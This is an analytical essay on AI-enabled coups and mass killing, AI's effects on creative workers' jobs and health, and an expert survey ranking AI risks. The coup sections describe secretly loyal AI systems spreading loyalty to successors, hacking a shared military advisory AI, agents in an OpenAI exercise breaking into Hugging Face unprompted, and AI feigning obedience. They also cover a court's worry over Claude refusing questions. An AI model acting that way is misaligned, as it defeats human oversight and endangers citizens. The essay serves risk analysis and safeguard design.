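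In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody intends a coup at this point, but later the head of state gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

Human soldiers have different consciences, families and fears, so a few may refuse an order even when most obey. A thousand robots running copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. Similarly, five people reviewing a bombing target will probably make the same mistake if they all rely on one database.

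Replacing soldiers requires a great many reliable robots, and Fearon's point about how slowly armies change applies here too, but replacing officials doesn't require robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI staff, a president could monitor far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that the police usually ignore. He could also put AI in charge of bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. Even if each step were legal, the result could be what Forethought calls an executive coup, in which a head of state dismantles the checks on his power.

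### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else, as a spy does. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the likeliest person to create one, and describes how it could spread:

1. The head of the company replaces most of its engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
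3. That generation builds its successors with the same loyalty, so he doesn't have to tamper with each of them.
4. The army buys systems designed by those successors, tests them, finds nothing wrong and deploys them.

So far, there is evidence only that part of this is possible. Researchers have deliberately trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which would be hard to hide from colleagues. It would be easier to hide if AI did most of the research.

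Detection would improve too. Auditors might search a model's training data for suspicious examples or test the model in thousands of imaginary situations. Nobody knows whether they would succeed against a company with the strongest AI, since it could have better tools than theirs and could withhold the data, citing commercial secrecy.

### Exclusive access and GPT-6 Astra

A small group might also gain AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers, compared with about 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. This estimate is very rough, with a range spanning a factor of 10,000, and it assumes that AI will use computing power about as efficiently as the human brain does.

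The group could use this workforce to design weapons in secret, or to hack an army's robots and turn them on the government. It might not need robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. Coups often work because they look unstoppable, so officers who believed the message might stay in their barracks.

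Since Forethought published its argument, AI has advanced most clearly in hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk and, according to Axios, said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic had earlier withheld Claude Mythos from the public while companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

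Restrictions like these make it harder for criminals to attack hospitals and power grids, but they also leave the strongest hacking tools with a few people chosen by a private company. Forethought recommends a similar first stage, in which the people who secure critical systems get cyber tools before anyone else and several independent parties monitor how they use them. Whether OpenAI's limit raises or lowers the risk of a coup depends on who the testers are and who checks their work. Hacking tools alone could not win a coup against an army that still consists mostly of people.

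### Proposed safeguards

Forethought's proposals include training AI to follow the law, refuse to help with a coup and refuse to insert hidden loyalties into other systems. No single person would command enough military AI to overthrow a government, and armies would buy from several suppliers so that one corrupted system could not control everything. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an uprising, so they could still refuse to attack, as the Alpha unit could in Moscow.

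Companies would need technical measures to enforce the rules. They could hire outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, require several people to approve changes to a model, and pay a team to attempt a simulated coup with the company's systems. These measures would have to work against the company's most senior staff, who usually have the power to ask for exceptions.

Forethought also wants many people, including legislators from every major party, to know about and use powerful AI. It opposes merging all the leading American projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

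Somebody strong enough to seize power may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came along. It also argues that some safeguards, such as the contract terms under which a government buys AI, can't be changed by one side alone.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

An American dispute in 2026 tested that idea about contracts. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two limits, one on mass surveillance of people inside the United States and one on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that current AI was too unreliable for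 such weapons, and that without proper oversight they could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, but he did not argue against them permanently.

According to Amodei, the department threatened to stop using Claude and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. He pointed out that it made little sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

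In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts disagreed about whether he could. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could cause deaths, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026). The majority held that the law didn't require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, while the dissenter thought it did. Anthropic asked the full court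 to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Nobody in this case has accused anyone of planning a coup. The department's position is partly reasonable, because the government that runs the armed forces is elected and a software company isn't. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says its limits concern only broad areas of use.

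The majority's concern also resembles the fear of hidden loyalties. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. An army in battle needs AI that obeys its commanders, but a safeguard against coups requires AI that refuses some orders. The disagreement is over who decides which orders the AI should refuse.

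The case suggests that contract terms are a weaker safeguard than Forethought hoped. The department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and look for a supplier that would accept the department's. A limit that applied to every supplier, such as a law passed by Congress, would be much harder to avoid.

### Deaths while power changes hands

A coup can succeed without killing anybody. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin, 2019) found deaths in just under half of 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers. The people Forethought worries about are mostly at the top too, which might suggest their coups would kill few people.

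But the reasons for the low death tolls may not carry over to AI. De Bruin also found that coups against military rulers were less violent than those against civilian dictators, partly because military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed. A ruler who can see that he has lost has less reason to fight. A ruler who thought his robots were loyal until they turned on him couldn't judge well whether he had lost.

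Plotters also usually have good reasons to avoid bloodshed. One is probably that they need the rest of the army to accept them, which is less likely if they kill its members. Plotters with enough machines that obey them wouldn't need that acceptance, so they would have less reason to avoid killing. But their advantage might be so large that nobody would resist.

A coup that partly succeeds may be the most dangerous kind. In July 1936, Spanish generals took over part of the country and failed in the rest, and the civil war that followed killed several hundred thousand people. Something similar could happen if plotters controlled some of an army's machines while loyal officers controlled the others. Otherwise, the seizure itself would more likely kill dozens or thousands of people than millions.

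### Killing by the government that follows

The argument that millions could die therefore depends mostly on what the new rulers do with their power. Forethought's only claim about this is that such a concentration of power could lead to atrocities. Political scientists who study mass killing provide more evidence, though none of it involves AI.

In *Death by Government* (1994), R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times the number who died in battle. He coined the word "democide" for such murders, and concluded that the more power a government has, the more likely it is to kill. If he is right, a ruler with more power than any earlier dictator would be extremely dangerous.

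Critics consider Rummel's totals much too high. He collected published estimates of very uneven quality and settled on figures between the lowest and the highest. This method tends to overestimate, because a wild guess can be many times the truth but can't fall below zero. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use archives that opened after the Soviet Union collapsed, puts the number of people deliberately killed at about 6 million, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

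The total also depends on what counts as murder. Rummel later added about 38 million deaths from the famine under Mao Zedong in China, after deciding that Mao had knowingly caused it. Even by much lower estimates, dictators killed millions of their own people, which democracies have rarely done.

In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino defines a mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He argues that leaders usually choose it to achieve their goals when other methods seem to have failed or to have too many drawbacks. A small group of leaders can carry it out with relatively few armed followers while most people stand by.

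If leaders need only a few willing killers, they have seldom had much trouble finding them, so robots would remove only a minor obstacle. This weakens part of the argument about AI. Refusals by soldiers may protect people better against coups than against massacres.

Still, soldiers who might one day stand trial have a reason to hold their fire. After Evo Morales, Bolivia's president, resigned in 2019 under pressure from the army, the new government issued a decree shielding soldiers from prosecution. De Bruin, in *Coups, protests, and violence*, wrote of repression without fear of punishment and expected the violence to continue. A ruler wouldn't have to offer machines immunity, because they don't fear punishment.

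A ruler who can use AI to watch everybody and arrest organisers before they gather may not need a massacre to stay in power. But AI could also make him less dependent on his people. Dictators have usually needed workers and taxpayers. Forethought compares an AI economy with an oil state, where the government depends less on its citizens because it lives off oil revenue. A government that got nearly all its income from AI would lose little money if many of its people died, so it might let them starve in a crisis.

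### A chain of probabilities

For AI to cause a mass killing through a coup, several things have to happen one after another. The probability of the whole sequence is:

P(mass killing) = P(capability) × P(attempt, given capability) × P(success, given attempt) × P(mass killing, given success)

"Capability" here means that AI becomes able to do enough of the work plotters now need people to do. The table lists the evidence for each link and gives invented low and high guesses for one country over the next few decades.

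| Link | Evidence | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Forecasts only | 20% | 80% |
| Attempt | Hundreds of past coups, few in stable democracies and none with such AI | 1% | 20% |
| Success | About half of past attempts succeeded | 25% | 75% |
| Mass killing | Studies of civil wars, collapsed governments and past coups | 2% | 30% |
| Whole chain | | 0.001% | 3.6% |

The high result is 3,600 times the low one, although none of the individual guesses is absurd. If such a mass killing would cause a million deaths, the expected toll ranges from 10 to 36,000. Estimating AI's contribution would also require subtracting coups that would have happened without it.

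Only the success rate of coup attempts has a reasonably solid historical basis. In a dataset by Powell and Thyne that Forethought uses, about half of the attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. But plotters choose when to act, so if AI improved their odds, more people might attempt coups without the success rate changing much.

The most useful work on how a seizure of power could lead to deaths is probably Barbara Harff's 2003 article *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* She examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997 and found that 35 of them (28%) led to genocide or political mass murder. Six risk factors distinguished those 35 cases from the rest with 74% accuracy. They included autocratic rule, an earlier genocide in the same country and leaders whose ideology excluded a group of people.

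The 28% is too high for an ordinary coup, because Harff looked only at countries already in severe trouble. Of more than 200 successful coups since 1950, only a small minority were followed by killing on the scale of Valentino's definition. In Indonesia, one of the worst cases, at least half a million people died after General Suharto's army took control in 1965. Chile is closer to the usual pattern of violent repression. Official commissions there attributed about 3,200 deaths and disappearances to the dictatorship that began with the 1973 coup, far fewer than the 50,000 deaths in Valentino's definition.

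Harff's factors suggest that the number of deaths would depend heavily on who took power. A technology executive who wanted to control the economy might kill very few people, while a nationalist leader who hated a minority might kill a great many. AI has no obvious effect on whether a leader hates a minority, but it would help him find its members.

### Whether sharing AI would prevent it

Some people think wide access to AI would restore the balance of power. If opposition parties, courts and newspapers have AI as good as the president's, they can use it to spot a plot, expose it and organise against it. Forethought largely agrees, and recommends sharing AI's planning and strategic abilities with the public wherever possible.

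But access to the same model doesn't make two groups equally strong. A president with the same AI as a newspaper may have an army and far more computers to run the AI on. Wide access to some abilities would also create other ways for people to die. Sharing the ability to design weapons, for example, could help small groups make the biological weapons that Fearon fears. So Forethought wants several government bodies to oversee military AI but doesn't want the public to have it.

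### Whether the machines would obey

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. The agents in OpenAI's safety exercise broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A general who planned to use similar agents to arrest the cabinet couldn't be sure that they would stop at arrests, and he could hardly rehearse the coup without alerting the police. Unreliable AI might therefore deter some plotters.

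Unreliable AI makes a coup less likely only if plotters can see in advance that it is unreliable. Forethought notes that if AI appeared obedient while pursuing its own aims, plotters might use it, succeed for a while and then lose power to it. If a coup went ahead, even ordinary mistakes by AI could increase the number of deaths, for example if armed drones sent to surround a parliament mistook a crowd's movements for an attack.

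### Tyranny with few deaths

A ruler could also use AI to stay in power for a very long time without killing many people. He could use it to read every message, jail a few thousand organisers, and replace strikers with machines. A dictator's rule can end when he dies or loses his allies' support, but this ruler could instruct AI to carry on his policies after his death. His subjects might live long and fairly comfortable lives without ever being able to choose or criticise their government.

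Protest has ended some such regimes. Dahl and Gleditsch, in IGCC's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, argue that a coup is more likely to lead to democracy when people mobilise. Strikes and marches work partly because rulers need workers to do their jobs and soldiers to act against the marchers. If AI could replace both, a country could lose its best way out of a dictatorship. Many people would consider that as bad as a war, but it would barely show up in a count of deaths.

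## Studies of AI's effect on creative workers' income, jobs and health

Lost commissions would barely show up in a count of deaths, but researchers can observe them far more easily than a possible future coup. Freelancing websites record which jobs clients post, how many people bid and what the winner earns. Much of the best evidence on creative workers' income comes from these sites, though it leaves out people who work through agents, publishers or employers.

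### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Economists compare freelancers whose work AI can do, such as copywriters, with freelancers whose work it can't, before and after the release of a new AI tool. The second group is a control group, as in the persuasion experiments, and is needed because freelance work also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

Demirci and colleagues found that adverts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to adverts for more manual work, and that adverts for image creation fell 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Hui and colleagues tracked freelancers and found smaller losses. After ChatGPT's release, those in exposed writing occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Among freelancers who still got some work, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital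 Platform Work* (2026) gives the falls as 4.7% in jobs and 5.1% in income. A fall in adverts doesn't reduce each writer's work by the same percentage, partly because some writers leave the site and the rest share the remaining jobs.

Top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have lost the most, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). Teutloff and colleagues found large falls in demand for writing and translation, sharpest for short jobs. But demand rose for skilled freelancers whose work AI assists, such as machine learning programmers, while it fell for beginners in the same fields.

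The results for image work conflict. Liu and colleagues, using data from the freelancing site Upwork, found fewer jobs in writing and coding but no such fall in image work. ChatGPT could only produce text at first, so a comparison based on its release could easily miss the effect of separate image generators.

Illustrators have also changed what they draw. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, people who drew characters from franchises such as Pokémon cut their uploads more when large numbers of AI images appeared in their franchise. They also avoided the tags that AI images used and spread their work over more franchises. Fewer uploads may not mean less income, though, because many people post on Pixiv for fun.

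Most of the freelance data come from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Models have improved greatly since then, so the losses may now be larger.

### Jobs and hours across the sector

The United States has lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative and media industries over four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. These figures come from the data journalist Joseph Politano's analysis of official statistics, reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. The data can't separate AI from other causes, so they don't establish the headline's claim. Graphic design, publishing, broadcasting and film lost the most jobs, but advertisers have been leaving publishers and broadcasters for years, and film studios cut back after a boom in streaming. Jobs in museums and the performing arts grew, which is consistent with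 AI causing the losses elsewhere, but also with audiences returning after the pandemic.

Some research finds little harm. Artists in the occupations most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022, according to Semafor's *AI is not replacing artists but is changing how they work*, which describes an analysis of Gallup polls. This is good evidence that AI had not caused a general collapse in artists' work by 2024. It is weaker evidence about their pay, because hours can also rise when a designer has to produce more versions for the same fee. Makridis, in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, raises the similar possibility that creative work takes more time before pay adjusts.

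Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, also reports good news. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found "redistribution rather than replacement", and American adverts for creative professionals rose over six months. These adverts are for jobs with employers, so they would not show whether a freelance illustrator had lost magazine clients. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells templates and other design material. It found that 58% used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial gain.

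### Reported losses and fears

The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, surveyed illustrators about their work and received 549 replies in 2026. According to Znews' *Ngày càng nhiều họa sĩ minh họa mất việc vì AI*, a Vietnamese report on the survey, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who blamed AI for lost work and could estimate the loss, over half had lost at least £2,500 and nearly a quarter had lost at least £10,000.

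These are serious losses for people with modest incomes, but the percentages may be too high. When the association invited illustrators to take the survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, it told them this was an important moment to make sure decision-makers understood their situation. People who had lost work had more reason to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 30% would appear in the results as 46%. The 2025 survey also had about 5,000 participants, so some of the rise since then could be due to a change in who answered. However, clients who switch to AI don't always tell the illustrator, so some people may have lost work to it without knowing.

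Surveys of other groups show that fear of AI can be far more common than reported losses. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (The Decoder) covers a survey by a Japanese freelancers' organisation that received 24,991 replies. *Half of surveyed UK novelists fear AI could replace their work entirely* (The Brighter Side of News) covers a University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, conducted between February and May 2025. *IA génératives* (IDBOOX, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of French writers and visual artists, which its organisers are now repeating.

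| | Say AI has already harmed their income or work | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese creative workers | 12% | 88.6% see a threat to their livelihood |
| British novelists | 39% | 85% expect to earn less in future |
| French writers and visual artists | 16% | 60% see a threat to their profession |

The novelists' figure partly reflects work other than novels. Most novelists can't live on their books and also take jobs in copywriting or translation, which the freelance studies found to be shrinking. Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. This group was more hostile to generative AI than the novelists, with 99% disliking it, and 54% said it had reduced their income. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and admit that people with strong negative views were probably more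 likely to take part.

Some figures are also still cited long after they were collected. *Brave New World?*, a report that British creative organisations published in January 2026, combines surveys from 2023 to 2025, according to The Stage's *On the brink*. One such survey, from January 2024, found that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council.

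### A forecast for music and film

The best-known forecast comes from the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), which represents and campaigns for creators. It paid the consultancy PMP Strategy to estimate how much income they would lose to AI. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with combined losses of €22 billion over five years. Translators who work on dubbing and subtitles would be the worst affected, with 56% of their revenue at risk.

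The consultants assumed that laws would not change, and estimated how quickly AI would spread partly from interviews with people in the industry. They expected AI music to make up about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028. If listeners ignore AI music, most of the predicted loss in music would disappear. The forecast describes what could happen if AI replaces human work quickly, and does not measure income that creators have already lost.

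### Harms that income figures miss

Artists' anger is often about consent. The children's illustrator Rob Biddulph, in TechRadar's *'I think that's a fight worth having'*, said that companies had trained AI on artists' work without asking or paying them, and that the same systems now compete with them. In the Cambridge survey, 59% of novelists knew that their work had been used to train AI without permission or payment. Some had found books on sale under their names that they hadn't written. Authors can object to this even if their sales hold up.

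Loss of craft is harder to measure. Clients now often send illustrators an AI image to copy or refine, and 36% of those in the 2026 survey had experienced this. Efi Chalikopoulou, who draws for the Financial Times, told reporters that early sketches can change the direction of a picture, so skipping them saves time but loses ideas. Simona Ciraolo, a children's author and illustrator, said that AI takes over the part of the work she enjoys most. Beginners may lose more than established artists. Biddulph fears that they will never get the small first commissions that people build careers on, and an artist in Jiang's survey described younger colleagues giving up because they saw no future in art. Lists of AI risks often call these losses the devaluation of human effort.

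Some artists now also have to prove that they made their own work. One told Jiang and colleagues that she recorded herself drawing in case someone accused her of using AI. She has much less at stake than the man in Gaza who had to convince strangers that he existed, but both problems arise because AI can make convincing fakes.

Some people who don't depend on commissions worry that AI will make culture more uniform. D&AD, a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, warns in its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) that AI "trends toward the average" when left alone. This is plausible, because these programs learn to produce likely text or pictures. But D&AD also thinks AI can help make award-winning work when combined with human judgement, and human studios were already producing many similar posters before 2022.

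### Copyright cases and settlements

Creators have had mixed results in court. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay a record $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. NerdHeadz's *AI and Artists in 2026* points out that this was not a payment for training. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025 but continued its lawsuit against another, Suno. Warner Music settled with both companies in November. Each of these settlements included a deal to license music. Also in November, the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against the image company Stability AI, while a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. American illustrators are separately suing Stability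 AI and Midjourney, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed.

The British government initially favoured letting AI companies train on any work unless its owner objected. Only 3% of the 10,112 people and organisations who answered its online consultation agreed, and 88% wanted to require a licence in every case, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training data* (2026). The government dropped this preference in March 2026 but hasn't ruled out a copyright exception for commercial AI. Some publishers are already selling training rights, and Bloomsbury is reportedly offering authors who opt in 20% of the proceeds.

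### Whether losing work can kill

An annual survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide found growing mental health problems while income growth declined, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). But the survey can't show that AI caused these problems, and distress is usually not fatal. The best-known evidence that losing a job can shorten a person's life comes from factory workers.

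Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, used the earnings records of a 5% sample of workers in Pennsylvania. They picked out men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, in firms with at least 50 workers. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. They then searched American death records up to 2006 and compared the displaced men with similar men who had kept their jobs or left for other reasons. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

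log odds of dying this year = δ × displaced + earlier earnings + age effect + year effect

Because death in any one year is rare, δ is roughly the proportional rise in the death rate. That rise was 50% to 100% in the year after displacement, enough to raise a man's normal risk of 4 in 1,000 to between 6 and 8 in 1,000. The effect shrank over time, but displaced men still had death rates 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If that continued for the rest of their lives, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. The effect was small for men displaced close to retirement.

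Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether their result could be explained by firms laying off sick workers first. Controlling for each man's earlier earnings, which poor health would probably have lowered, hardly changed the result. They also compared whole firms, including the men who stayed, so that a firm's choice of whom to dismiss could not affect the comparison, and found consistent results. They left out men who died in the year of the layoffs, because a death can look like a departure in the records.

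Lost income seems to explain much of the effect. Displaced men earned about 40% less than expected in the year after losing their jobs, and still about 15% less after 11 years. Lower average earnings alone could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in deaths, and less stable earnings for roughly another fifth.

### How steelworkers differ from illustrators

The Pennsylvanian men lost secure jobs during a severe recession, many of them in steel or other heavy industry. Sullivan and von Wachter think their estimates may therefore be somewhat too high for the average displaced worker. They couldn't study women because too few had held such stable jobs, whereas most of the novelists in the Cambridge survey were women.

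A freelance illustrator usually loses clients one at a time and may keep some of them. Her income was unstable before AI, so she may be better prepared for a bad year than a steelworker who expected to stay until he retired. But she has no redundancy pay and often little savings. In the Pennsylvanian data, men with more variable earnings died sooner even if they kept their jobs, so freelancers may face part of this risk even when they have work. The percentage rise in deaths was also larger among men under 45, which is a bad sign for people early in their careers.

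The effects of losing a job also depend on the country. An illustrator in America can lose her health insurance along with her job, while one in Britain keeps her access to the National Health Service. Sullivan and von Wachter describe mixed results from Europe. Swedish men whose workplaces closed had higher death rates for up to four years, and researchers found a somewhat higher risk in Norway but no effect in Finland.

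### Newer work on job loss and deaths

Later research also links job loss to deaths, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. In 2020 Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues compared American counties where a car assembly plant had closed with similar counties where the plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdoses among working-age adults were about 85% higher than expected. A collapse in the market for illustration would probably not damage communities in the same way, because whole towns depended on the car plants, while illustrators live scattered among people with other jobs.

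Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter studied a group closer to Biddulph's beginners, Americans who started work during the recession of the early 1980s. They found in 2020 that this group had higher death rates from their late thirties onwards, from causes including heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses. If AI removes entry-level work in many careers, any resulting deaths could therefore take decades to appear.

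But recessions don't always raise the total number of deaths. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that the Great Recession, which began in 2007, lowered American death rates by about 2%, partly by reducing air pollution. This is compatible with the Pennsylvanian result, since a recession can harm the people who lose their jobs while cleaner air helps everyone else. AI would bring little of this benefit if it took illustrators' work while the rest of the economy kept growing.

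### A rough number of deaths

Applying the Pennsylvanian figures to the 200,000 American jobs gives only an illustrative estimate. At a normal rate of 4 deaths per 1,000, about 800 of 200,000 people would die in a year. A rise of 50% to 100% would add 400 to 800 deaths in the year after they lost their jobs, and a lasting rise of 10% to 15% would add 80 to 120 a year, more as they aged. If AI caused a quarter of the job losses, it would account for 100 to 200 of the added deaths in the first year.

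This estimate could be far too high. The 200,000 is a net fall in jobs, including some that ended when people retired or moved to better work, and losing a job may harm a young designer much less than a steelworker. The estimate could also be too low, because official counts of company jobs leave out most freelancers. Even the lower figures are too large to assume that disrupting creative work causes no deaths.

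None of the studies of creative workers described here recorded deaths, so none links AI's disruption of creative work to a death. Surveys of the usual size are too small to detect a rise in deaths. Among 549 illustrators, one would expect about two deaths in a normal year, and a 50% rise would mean one more. Researchers would need data on tens of thousands of people, including who lost work to AI. Sweden, Denmark and Finland would be good places to start because they can link tax records to death records for their whole populations. Researchers could perhaps begin with translators, who were among the first to lose work.

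## Surveys that rank deadly and economic harms on one scale

Death records can't count the deaths from a war that hasn't started, though they might one day show whether losing work to AI shortens translators' lives. One way to compare these harms now is to ask experts to rate both. The most detailed attempt is probably *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It is based on a survey that 272 experts from 37 countries completed between September and November 2025.

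The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous reasons, and could then change their own answers. This removes some disagreements caused by misreading a question, and lets experts disagree with prominent colleagues without doing so in public. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

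The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated the risk of AI decisions being hard to understand, but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. For example, an expert might give 5 points to "negligible", 10 to "minor", 30 to "substantial", 35 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic". The chance of catastrophe would then be 20%, and the average severity would be 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5.

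The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new protections against AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and affordable efforts. The researchers deliberately left the second description vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict new law.

### The five levels of harm

The levels cover ten areas of harm, from injuries to privacy. Three of the ten matter most for comparing politics with creative work.

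| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
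| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that can't be reversed |

On this scale, interference in an election is only a level 2 harm, the same level as losing a few hundred thousand dollars. A coup that ended democracy in one country would be level 4, and would reach level 5 only if it also did catastrophic damage in some other area.

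### What the experts expect by 2030

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. The table shows the risks closest to the claim about politics and creative work. The brackets give 95% intervals, which show how much the average might have changed with a slightly different group of experts.

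| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
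| Disinformation and influence | 96 | 3.44 or less | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 51 | 3.44 or less | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |

"False information" means mistakes that AI spreads by accident, while "disinformation and influence" means deliberate propaganda, surveillance and censorship. "Devaluation of human effort" includes the disruption of creative industries. The article's text gives no separate figures for disinformation and influence or for devaluation of human effort, but neither is among the five risks with the highest average severity. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more, so both must lie between 5% and 10%.

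The ranking supports the claim that military and political uses are more dangerous, though less clearly than the order suggests. The intervals for weapons, power centralization and competitive dynamics overlap too much to rank the three reliably. Deliberate propaganda, the closest match to political manipulation, could be anywhere from slightly to far below them, and it might even score lower than the devaluation of human effort.

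The figure for competitive dynamics fell the most with mitigations, from about 17% to 7%. The experts may think races are fairly easy to slow down. One wrote that AI companies could police each other through a shared insurance company, with small nudges from governments, but was less certain about races between countries. The researchers point out that a risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall, and that their survey can't separate the two explanations.

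The percentages also can't be combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and would probably occur together. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

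### Catastrophe without a death

The 21% chance of catastrophe that experts gave for weapons includes outcomes with fewer than a million deaths, because "more than 1 million deaths" is only one way to reach level 5, the catastrophic level. According to MIT FutureTech's dashboard for the results, experts were to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost banks $120 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

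One expert complained about this in the survey. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the expert wrote, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if AI was making society richer overall. Another argued that fraud using AI already costs more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over the five years.

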